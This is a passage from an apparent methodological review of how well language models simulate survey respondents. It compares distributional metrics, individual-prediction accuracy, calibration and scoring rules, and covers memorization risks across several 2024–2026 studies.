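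Chae and colleagues then audited four open models with three kinds of prompt, simulating 300 respondents per country. The first prompt named only the country. The second gave each respondent a short character profile, and the third a detailed list of traits such as occupation, religion and political leaning. Qwen3.5-27B produced these results:

| Prompt | JS, World Values Survey | CDP | JS, personality test | CDP |
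|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439 | 0.343 | 501 |
| Short profile | 0.123 | 61 | 0.173 | 48 |
| Detailed profile | 0.085 | 27 | 0.140 | 31 |

Across the eight comparisons (four models on two surveys), the detailed profile had the lowest JS in six and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven. But it also had the lowest CDP in all eight, keeping only 14 to 59 percent of the human divergence. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences in shares, so those differences were very roughly 40 to 75 percent of their real size. The country-only prompt produced caricature every time, with CDPs of 184 to 501, probably because all 300 respondents from a country received the same prompt and gave much the same answer, which exaggerated small national tendencies.

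The audit shows that simulated answers can score better on distance while preserving differences between countries less well. It is weaker evidence that detailed profiles generally reduce those differences, because the researchers drew the traits from the same list for every country without adjusting them to the local population. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely to be religious as a simulated German, which removed a real difference before the model answered any questions.

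Sampling noise, by contrast, raises CDP. For Qwen3.5-27B on the personality test, the detailed profile's CD was about 0.0014, and resampling the respondents added nearly the same amount. Most of the remaining 31 percent may therefore be noise.

A model can also have a CDP near 100 and still match the real answers poorly overall. With the short profile, Gemma-3-4B had a CDP of 99 on the World Values Survey, but its JS divergence from the real answers was 0.331, one of the worst in the audit.

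### The right size in the wrong direction

CDP does not measure the direction of differences between groups. A model that swapped the answers of people over 50 with those of the younger half would have a CDP of exactly 100. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check on the order of countries.

Models can get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 65 or over in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. Younger adults were lonelier in all four countries, by 0.89 to 1.30 points. The gap was reversed among simulated respondents from Mistral Small 4 in France, Italy and Poland, and among those from GPT-5.6 Terra in Italy and Poland. In France, younger adults were lonelier by 1.00 point, but Mistral's simulated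 older adults were lonelier by 0.93, so a metric that compared only the sizes of the gaps would have rated them a close match.

Asking the models to state the distribution for each age group reduced the error in the gap for Mistral and Terra in every country. Terra's stated gap for France was 0.95, in the right direction. But the gap alone is not a sufficient test, because DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated the French gap almost exactly while underestimating loneliness in both age groups by about 0.7 points.

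Eriksson and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting separately how much societies differ and whether the right societies score high. Prompting in local languages instead of English removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, but the differences between societies matched the real ones better in only two of the four models. An intervention that raises a low CDP may likewise make a model's answers differ more between countries without making them more accurate.

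### When a person belongs to two groups

Real people belong to several groups at once, so a simulated Black Republican should reflect both attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether models combine attributes, using the 15 Pew surveys and eight models from their work on sampling noise. They describe each group by a steering vector, the difference between its answer shares and the whole population's:

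s(group) = shares of the group − shares of the population.

For people over 50 on the worry item, the vector is (0.20, −0.05, −0.10, −0.05). Unlike CDP, it keeps the direction of each difference. A model's steering vector is the difference between its answers for the group and its answers for an average American.

GPT-4o-mini exaggerated some differences between groups and erased others. On worry about paying bills, 34 percent of the population answered "a lot", 40 percent "a little" and 26 percent "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12, 43 and 45 percent. The model shifted high earners' answers in roughly the right direction but 2.5 times too far. On worry about jobs, the total variation distance between Hispanic respondents and the population was 0.23, but the model gave exactly the same answers for Hispanic respondents as for everyone else.

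Among real people, the steering vectors of single attributes nearly add up, which is why simple addition predicted the answers of groups such as Black Republicans better than GPT-4o-mini did. To find out whether models also add attributes, Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at the models' errors. Each attribute has a bias vector,

e(group) = model's shares − real shares,

which serves as a tracer. If a model uses both attributes, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of the two single errors. If it uses only one, the error for the pair should resemble that attribute's error alone.

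Suppose a model's error is (0.10, −0.10, 0, 0) for people over 50 and (0, 0, 0.10, −0.10) for city residents. The sum of these errors is (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, −0.10), and the model's error for city residents over 50 is (0.09, −0.10, 0.01, 0). The researchers compare the directions of errors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The error for city residents over 50 has a similarity of 0.996 to the age error and 0.74 to the sum, so it is closer in direction to the error for age alone.

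The better of the two single attributes beat the sum in 75.3 to 81.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 79.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, the two newest models. Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both attributes into account, or to reason step by step first, barely changed its figure.

A win rate of 78 percent is hard to interpret because the single-attribute explanation has two chances to win and the sum has only one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial pairs from GPT-4o-mini's measured errors and its real variation between runs. When they constructed the pairs by adding both errors, a single attribute still won 40.3 percent of the time. When they used only one error, it won 84.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini's actual rate of 78.4 percent can then be placed between these limits:

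(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87,

where 0 means full addition and 1 means that only one attribute counts. With limits based on each model's own noise, the eight models score between 0.83 and 0.95.

All of a model's errors share a component, its error about the population as a whole. Adding two bias vectors counts this component twice, which could distort the comparison. The component is large, at 0.8 to 1.0 times the size of the error for a pair. Subtracting it once from the sum gives scores of 0.80 to 0.95, so the conclusion still holds. The test cannot distinguish a model that ignores the second attribute from one that gives it very little weight.

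A separate test with steering vectors compares models directly with people. For real groups, the sum beat the better single attribute in 44.4 percent of cases, close to the 49.3 percent expected from perfect addition with the same sampling noise. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum won in only 9.3 percent of cases, when 29.7 percent was attainable. With three attributes, the full sum of a model's errors won in at most 10 percent of cases, compared with about 67 percent for a model that added all three.

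The attribute that dominates a model's answers is often the one that matters less to people's real opinions. The dominant attribute was the one that mattered more in 53 to 58 percent of cases, only 3 to 7 points above chance. Models kept gender 12.5 points more often than the human data warranted. They kept race 9.5 points and religion 5.0 points less often than warranted, although these two attributes separate real Americans' opinions the most. They kept race too rarely even in the survey about racial issues. GPT-4o-mini kept Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish identities about 20 points too rarely and White identity 16 points too often. The underuse of race was weaker in GPT-5.5 but just as strong in Claude Sonnet 5. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also underused race, so assistant training did not create the problem in that model.

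Measuring distance from the real answers would not have revealed any of this. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers for each pair with the combination of its own single-attribute answers, the average TV rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The single-attribute answers are so inaccurate that combining them properly does not help. Neglecting an attribute would start to reduce accuracy once models described single groups well. All of this evidence comes from American surveys in English and prompts that list demographic traits, so prompts with longer life stories might produce different results.

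### Identical shares, opposite links

Scores that treat each question separately also omit which opinions go together. Suppose a survey asks whether people worry about a danger and whether they favor spending money on it, and two populations answer as follows:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, in favor | 40% | 10% |
| Worried, against | 10% | 40% |
| Not worried, in favor | 10% | 40% |
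| Not worried, against | 40% | 10% |

In both populations, half the people worry and half favor spending, so any distance between their answer shares is zero on both questions. But the correlation between worry and support is 0.6 in population 1 and −0.6 in population 2. Drawing each answer separately from the correct shares would give a correlation of zero, with 25 percent in each row.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested both the shares of each answer and the correlations between questions. They compared two ways of steering Phi-3, a small model, toward ten groups in the World Values Survey, such as women, Germans and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times.

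Fine-tuning matched the answer shares better than persona prompting for eight of the ten groups. For every pair of questions, the researchers also measured whether groups with a higher average answer to one had a higher average answer to the other. They compared these correlations in the model's answers with those in the human answers, first for single questions and then for 12 broad topics. In the table, "pattern" is the correlation between the two sets of correlations (higher is better), and "error" is the root-mean-square difference between them (lower is better).

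| | Pattern, questions | Error, questions | Pattern, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |

Persona prompting did slightly better on three of the four measures, which reverses the ranking by answer shares. Neither method came near the human pattern, although two random halves of the survey reproduced it almost perfectly. The reversal is less certain than the finding that both methods fall short, because fine-tuning had the smaller error on single questions and the study covers only one small model.

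These correlations are between group averages. Two opinions can be correlated across ten groups and still be almost unrelated among the members of each group. To study how one person's answers relate to each other, a researcher needs simulated respondents who each answer the whole questionnaire.

### Simulated people who are too consistent

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones from three US surveys. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-6.1-Sol the real respondents' demographic and political profiles. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.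 GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from real people, but it answered all the questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

After Bang and colleagues adjusted each question's answer shares to match people's, correlations between unrelated issues on one survey were still 1.54 and 2.43 times the human level for the two open models.

A researcher can reduce excessive correlations by making the answers more random, which improves the score without making the simulated people more realistic. If repeated answers to each of two questions correlate at 0.5, randomness halves the correlation between the questions. Bang and colleagues found this effect with common remedies such as a higher temperature, invented life stories and instructions to avoid party lines. With these remedies, people simulated by Qwen were 33 to 59 percent as consistent between two rounds of questions as real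 people were over ten days.

Reports of correlations therefore need to include a measure of how stable each simulated person's answers are. Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona lasting traits, such as its interest in politics and the issues on which it disagrees with its party. At the same level of stability, this method had lower correlation errors than every alternative in all six combinations of model and survey they tested, but its errors were still larger than those between two human samples.

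Excessive consistency also makes simulated people differ in fewer distinct ways. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real people's profiles and used 15 attitude questions from the European Social Survey. They summarized the answers by an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if one underlying attitude determined every answer. It was 9.7 for real people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

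Such errors can create false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked seven indirect effects (one attitude influencing another through a third) that were absent from their human data. Four of them were statistically significant in the simulated responses.

### Comparing whole answer profiles

Correlations cover two questions at a time, so they can miss combinations of three or more answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare complete sets of answers instead. For each real respondent, they find the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and record the distance. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, a value that only the worst-matched 5 percent of people exceed, and divide it by the same figure for each person's nearest real neighbor:

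respondent coverage gap = distance to nearest simulated person / distance to nearest other real person.

A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample covers people as well as another human sample would. The table gives results for 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies:

| | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
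| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same, with answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Human shares and pairwise correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Before correction, all six models did worse than a method that ignores every link between questions. With corrected shares, they did slightly better than that method, so their answers contain some useful links, but far fewer than a simple statistical model captures. The two statistical methods had an advantage because they were fitted to the same people they were scored on. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap in some settings, but none beat the method in the last row.

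Kumagae and Kaneko also found that the separately drawn answers scored about as well as a real half of the sample on a summary measure of correlations. This is probably because most pairs among 100 varied questions are only weakly related, so assuming zero correlation is nearly right on average. A researcher who reports an average correlation error should therefore also report the error for separately drawn answers, and give separate results for the pairs of questions that are strongly linked among people.

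## Matching a population versus predicting individuals

A simulated sample can have the same mix of answers as the population even if the model cannot predict any particular person's answer. Predicting a known individual's answer is a different task. Researchers usually score it by accuracy, the share of people whose answer the model gets right. A change that raises accuracy can worsen the match with the population.

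### Accuracy rewards the most popular answer

Suppose a model has to guess each person's answer to the worry item and knows nothing about them. If its guesses have the shares q(a), then

expected accuracy = Σ p(a) × q(a).

The model's expected accuracy is a weighted average of the human shares, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The model reaches this maximum by always guessing "a lot", which is right for 40 percent of people but gives a TV of 0.60. Drawing each guess at random from the true shares gives a TV of 0, apart from sampling noise, but is right only 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 30 percent of the time.

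The table adds guesses by a model that knows whether each person is over 50.

| Guess for each person | Correct | TV of all guesses from people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 40% | 0.60 |
| Random draw from the population's shares | 30% | 0 |
| Most common answer in the person's age group | 47.5% | 0.30 |
| Random draw from the age group's shares | 35.5% | 0 |
| The person's actual answer | 100% | 0 |
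| Everyone's actual answers, shuffled | 30% | 0 |

Giving a model people's ages helps it both match the population's distribution of answers and predict individuals' answers more accurately. The two goals still conflict unless the information provided reveals each person's actual answer.

The last two rows contain the same guesses, so any distance between answer distributions gives them the same score. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted the answers of 1,728 people from detailed profiles, and its predictions explained 4.4 percent of the variation around the average answer to each question. When the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else, the figure fell below 0.04 percent. The profiles had therefore given the model some information about individuals, though not much.

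### Two senses of calibration

In the usual sense, a forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. For a model taking a test with an answer key, the event is a correct answer. As the model learns more, its probabilities can move toward 0 and 1 and remain calibrated.

For opinion distributions, a model's forecast is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population gives a certain answer. If 40 percent of the population answers "a lot", a calibrated model gives that answer a probability of 40 percent. Learning more about the population will not raise this probability, because the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among people. If the model makes the same forecast for everyone, calibration requires its distribution q to equal the population's distribution p, which is equivalent to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.

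A model can also make different forecasts for different people. These forecasts are calibrated if, among people with the same forecast, the share giving each answer equals its forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts always average to the population's shares, but uncalibrated forecasts can too. For example, Model L doubles the differences between the two age groups and still matches the population exactly. It gives people over 50 an 80 percent chance of answering "a lot", but only 60 percent of them do.

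### Log loss and Brier score

Averaging the log loss, −ln q(a), over the population and adding and subtracting Σ p(a) ln p(a) gives

−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)].

The expected log loss on individuals is the entropy of people's answers plus the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. The entropy measures how much people disagree.

The entropy of the worry item is 1.280 nats. Model B, which answers (0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10), has a KL of 0.032, so its log loss is 1.280 + 0.032 = 1.312. A uniform guess has a log loss of 1.386. Entropy is the same for every model, so log loss and KL rank the models identically if each model makes one forecast for everyone.

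The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, counting the chosen answer as 1 and the others as 0. Its average splits in the same way:

average Brier score = [1 − Σ p(a)²] + Σ [q(a) − p(a)]².

On the worry item, the first term is 0.70, the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. The second term is the squared distance between the two distributions, which is 0.02 for model B. Forecasting "a lot" with certainty for every person gives a Brier score of 1.20, while forecasting the true shares gives 0.70.

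Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Accuracy is not a proper rule, because every forecast that gives "a lot" the highest probability is right for the same 40 percent of people. Asking a model for probabilities and scoring them with a proper rule therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate the popular answer.

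With small samples, sampling noise can bias the measured difference between two models under TV, but not under the two scores, because both are averages over respondents. Either score can be compared across questions only after subtracting the first term, because the minimum score is higher on questions where people disagree more.

### Calibrated but uninformative

When forecasts differ between people, the Brier score has three parts:

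average Brier score = disagreement + miscalibration − resolution.

Disagreement is the 0.70 from before. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and the actual shares among the people who received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those actual shares and the whole population's, so it is high when the forecasts separate people who answer differently. For three ways of forecasting the worry item, the parts are:

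| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population's shares for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Shares of the person's age group | 0 | 0.055 | 0.645 |
| Model L | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.700 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who worries more. Model L separates the age groups but exaggerates their differences, and the error this adds exactly cancels the gain from separating them. If such forecasts were possible here, tripling the real differences would be worse than ignoring age.

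Log loss splits similarly. Knowing the age group lowers it by 0.096 nats, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' answer distributions. Model L has infinite log loss because it assigns zero probability to people over 50 answering "a little" or "not at all".

Park, Zou and colleagues measured both properties in real forecasts in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They held two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults, who also answered surveys, and had a model simulate each person. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities for 200 participants' answers to questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US attitudes.

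| Information about the person | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's own shares) | – | about 0.057 |
| Demographics | 0.0001 | 0.062 |
| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.0014 | 0.102 |

Resolution in the first row is above zero because the calculation pools all questions, so a forecast gets some resolution just by reflecting which answers are popular. All the forecasts were well calibrated. The demographic ones were the best calibrated but barely more informative than the overall shares, so a researcher who checked only calibration would have preferred the least informative simulation.

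### Studies that score both

The AlignSurvey benchmark, by Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), gives a model a person's demographic profile and a question, and asks for one answer. It scores how accurately the model predicts individuals, then pools the answers and computes the WD between the model's shares for each option and people's shares. The table shows results with no examples in the prompt for the researchers' own survey, the China Household Income Project and the GSS.

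| Survey | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, WD | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 46.56% | 2.13 | 42.11% | 1.78 |
| Household Income Project | 53.43% | 1.93 | 47.21% | 1.89 |
| GSS | 32.79% | 1.11 | 33.94% | 1.22 |

On every survey, the more accurate of the two models is further from the population. Some of the gaps are small, but the one in the first row is clear. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had the lowest WD on the GSS of any untrained model (0.79), although its accuracy was only 29.39 percent.

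Training can improve both scores. After Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on social surveys, including answers from these three, its accuracy on their own survey rose from 16.39 to 55.47 percent and its WD fell from 1.85 to 0.05. Accuracy before training was so low that the model may often have failed to give a usable answer, which would inflate the improvement. The main results also lack a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so it is unclear how much of the 55.47 percent reflects knowledge of individuals.

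Chen and colleagues included such baselines, including a demographic lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. They also compared prompts that ask for a person's single answer with prompts that ask for a probability for each option. For the second kind, they counted the most probable option as the model's guess.

| Survey and model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, probabilities | JS, single answer | JS, probabilities | Accuracy of lookup table |
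|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 0.082 | 0.017 | 58.9% |
| GSS, Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 0.072 | 0.016 | 58.9% |
| World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.6% | 27.7% | 0.274 | 0.037 | 38.8% |
| World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 26.7% | 0.293 | 0.046 | 38.8% |

Asking for probabilities cut the JS divergence by more than three-quarters in every row but raised accuracy by at most about four points. On the World Values Survey, both models came close to the population's shares but were 11 or 12 points less accurate than the lookup table at predicting individuals.

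Proper scoring led to the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly worse log loss than the lookup table, at 0.84 versus 0.81 on the GSS and 1.88 versus 1.85 on the World Values Survey. The models tend to exaggerate group differences, which may explain part of this, since such errors can cancel in the pooled shares but not in scores on individuals. The lookup table also had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues built it from other people's answers to the same questions.

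### From silicon samples to simulated individuals

Interest in simulated respondents grew after Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 first-person descriptions based on the demographics of real survey participants. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples" and proposed four criteria for "algorithmic fidelity", a model's ability to reproduce the patterns of attitudes in many different groups. Their claim was about groups, but because each simulated respondent corresponds to a real person, researchers can also score predictions for individuals.

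Ahn and colleagues evaluated GPT-3's predictions for four attitude questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies. For the typical question, the spread of the predictions was 99 percent of the human spread. Yet the predictions explained only 10.8 percent of the variation around the average answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect prediction, GPT-3 scored 75.3. A baseline that gave everyone the average answer scored 76.6, even though its predictions had no spread.

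Park and colleagues aimed at individuals from the start. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked the same questions again two weeks later and computed

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy / person's agreement with their own earlier answers.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in the original 2024 study, interview-based agents reached about 85 percent on this measure and agents with only demographics reached about 70 percent. Participants repeated only about 80 percent of their own answers, so the share of answers that the interview-based agents got right was below 70 percent.

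Normalized accuracy also looks high for predictions that contain no personal information. The table uses accuracies from the revised study, and its last two columns are calculated from them. On the final column's scale, predicting the most common answer scores 0 and matching people's own consistency scores 100.

| Prediction of GSS answers | Accuracy | Divided by people's consistency | Share of the gap closed |
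|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| People's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The demographic simulation scores 0.76, barely above the 0.75 from always giving the most common answer. The interviews made a real difference, which the last column shows better than the normalized score does.

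Normalized accuracy can exceed 1 because a model can always predict a person's most likely answer, while the person's consistency is measured between two answers that both vary. Suppose someone answers "a lot" to the worry item on 80 percent of days and "some" on the rest. Their answers on two occasions agree 0.80² + 0.20² = 68 percent of the time. A model that always predicts "a lot" is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

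Better information about individuals also improved the match with the sample. The average WD from people's answers was 0.31 steps for the demographic simulation and 0.16 for the one that used interviews and surveys. But the participants' second round of answers was only 0.03 steps from their first. Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee a faithful simulation of the population.

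In the study's five economic games, participants divided real money. A model trained only on demographics and other participants' choices predicted the same answer for everyone in each game. Its average error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.29 of the simulation that used interviews and surveys, even though it reproduced none of the differences between people.

### Later tests of individual prediction

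Other tests have been less favorable. For the Twin-2K-500 data set, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. Its creators then used a model to build a "digital twin" of each person. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the evaluation, the twins predicted people's answers 89.0 percent as accurately as people's own repeated answers did. Predicting the average answer to each question for everyone did better, at 92.6 percent.

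About 61 percent of the variation around the average answers was stable over roughly four weeks, but the twins explained only 5.3 percent of the variation, so their errors were not mainly due to people changing their minds. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions. Someone may like jazz but dislike cilantro, for example, and such tastes are hard to predict from a general profile.

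A related project tested digital twins of people from the same panel on 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues report that the correlation between the twins and the people they were modeled on averaged only about 0.2 across the outcomes. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that in one of these studies, the twins' average scores were close to people's, but their individual scores varied less.

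Ahn and colleagues also found that training can bring the spread of a model's answers closer to the human spread while making its predictions of individuals worse. Training GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions for the new studies from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the question-specific variation it explained fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the total, so much of the added variation did not match the actual differences between individuals. Its average answers also moved further from people's.

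These results and the revised study by Park and colleagues differ partly in the questions they use. The GSS asks mostly about politics, religion and social life, subjects on which interviews and other survey answers are informative. The twins also did much better on policy questions, where their question-specific differences explained 13.4 percent of the variation, compared with 0.4 percent on other subjects. Scoring also matters, because predicting the average works well when near misses earn credit, but less well when only exact matches count. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. The studies suggest that models can predict individuals' answers on subjects closely related to the information they have about those people, but that success on one set of questions is weak evidence of success on another.

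Predictions for groups often fail to beat simple averages, too. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), models were more accurate than a baseline that used no demographic information in only seven of 164 combinations.

### Calibrating preferences between responses

Calibration to a population also applies to judgments of a chatbot's replies. If 60 percent of annotators prefer reply 1 to reply 2, a single reward model, which scores candidate replies during training, still ranks the same reply first every time. Training the chatbot to earn high scores can then make it almost always give the reply that only 60 percent preferred.

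Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the models that prefer reply 1 equals the share of annotators who do. Its error is

calibration error = average of [weight preferring reply 1 − share preferring reply 1]².

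For the 60–40 pair, a single model that sides with the majority has an error of (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. Two models with weights of 0.60 and 0.40 have an error of 0 if the first sides with the majority and the second with the minority. But it is difficult to fit every other pair with the same models and weights.

A small ensemble of reward models can come close to matching the share of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair. Suppose each model copied the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator. If a share s of annotators prefer one answer, the expected squared error of k equally weighted models is s(1 − s)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five models would be enough to keep this error at or below 0.01, however many annotators there are. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption, that finding a perfectly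 calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. They instead train one reward model at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

They tested this on four data sets, three with human annotators and one with model-generated scores. Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors on new prompts than the best possible single reward model, which always sides with the majority. But that single model is easy to beat when opinion is divided. An equally weighted ensemble of a reward model and its exact opposite predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. This prediction has a lower error than always siding with the majority whenever the average majority is below 75 percent, as it was in two of the data sets (63 and 74 percent). A comparison with the constant 50–50 forecast would better show what the ensembles had learned.

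The method does not try to predict which annotator preferred which reply, and Halpern and colleagues do not report accuracy because they consider it meaningless for this task. Different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts Y first. If all six possible rankings are equally common instead, the pairs still split 50–50, but a third of people put Y first. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still misstate how many people consider a reply the best of three.

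### Choosing a score for the use

Someone who wants to forecast a poll should score a model by the distance between its predicted distribution of answers and the actual one. Accuracy at predicting individuals is irrelevant for this purpose, and choosing a model by that accuracy could favor one that exaggerates the shares of popular answers.

A personalized assistant needs to suit each user, and Wu and Bodhwani note that calibration to a population does not guarantee a suitable response for any particular user. The assistant's developer should score its predictions for individual users, preferably with log loss or the Brier score, and compare the results with those of a forecast that gives every user the population's overall shares. Only an improvement on that forecast shows that the model uses information about the individual user.

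Filling in missing survey answers may call for either score. The most probable answer is the right choice when the researcher needs the best guess about one respondent. Drawing each missing answer at random from the predicted probabilities is better for estimating the distribution of opinion, even though more individual entries will be wrong. With no information about the respondents, random drawing would lower accuracy on the worry item from 40 to 30 percent but keep all four answers in their true proportions.

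Simulated panels used to compare groups need forecasts that are calibrated within each group and distinguish between the groups. Reporting miscalibration and resolution separately shows whether a poor score comes from exaggerating differences between groups or failing to capture them.

Few studies test individual predictions in a way that could support claims about specific people. Among 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents, Ahn and colleagues found 35 that tested only average answers and 11 that tested distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, but none reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer for every participant.

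## Whether a good score carries over to new questions

Pollsters publish their results, and language models learn from much of the public web, so a model may have memorized the answer shares that researchers later ask it to estimate. A model can get an excellent score by recalling a published table, but this does not help a researcher who wants an estimate for a question that nobody has asked yet.

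Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. One model has memorized the results for 40 of them, which it matches exactly, and has a TV of 0.25 on the other 60, for an average of 0.15. A second model was not trained on any of the results and has a TV of 0.18 throughout. The first model ranks higher on the benchmark, but it would do worse on new questions, with a TV of 0.25 against 0.18.

### Designs that separate recall from inference

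| What is new in the test | What it rules out | What can still help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions held out of fine-tuning | Repeating the fine-tuning data | Results in the web text from its original training |
| Groups held out of fine-tuning | Learning each group's answers by heart | Similar groups in the fine-tuning data |
| A later wave of the survey | Recall of that wave, if the model's training ended earlier | Copying the previous wave |
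| Predictions registered before fieldwork | Any knowledge of the results, by the model or the researchers | Results of similar earlier questions |

Using a recent survey guards against recall only if the model's training ended before the survey date. In *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 questions released in 2025 to reduce this risk. But two of the models date from December 2025, so their training data may have included some of the results.

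A later wave is also a weak test if it repeats old questions and opinion is stable. The Baltimore Area Survey asked adults in Baltimore City and Baltimore County 44 questions in the same form in 2025 and 2026. The rank correlation between the two years' average answers was 0.98, where 1 means the questions ranked in exactly the same order. Copying the 2025 averages would therefore have predicted the 2026 order almost perfectly.

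*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a study of this survey by Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, includes an example of such copying. The prompts contained people's 2025 answers to six items about transport problems, and the simulated respondents repeated those answers every time. Their averages were within 0.03 of the 2026 results on a scale from 0 to 1. They also copied people's 2025 answers on whether their windows had been open in the past day. As a result, 64 percent of the simulated respondents said yes, compared with only 37.5 percent of people in 2026.

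### The Baltimore study

The main test used 22 questions that were not on the previous year's list, apart from the one about open windows. For each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025, GPT-4.1 received a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions, then answered the new ones. The researchers registered the predictions, tests and thresholds on July 8, 2026, before fieldwork began, and 1,161 people then took the survey.

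Bafna and colleagues wanted to know whether simulations could help survey designers choose among draft questions. They ranked the questions by average answer, variance and the gap between two groups, and correlated the model's ranking with the human one. They also split the respondents into random halves to measure noise. The table's last column is calculated from the split-half figure with the Spearman–Brown formula, which is only approximate for ranks.

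| Questions ranked by | Model and all respondents | Model and half the respondents | Two halves of the respondents | Ceiling for all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| City–county gap | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black–White gap | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
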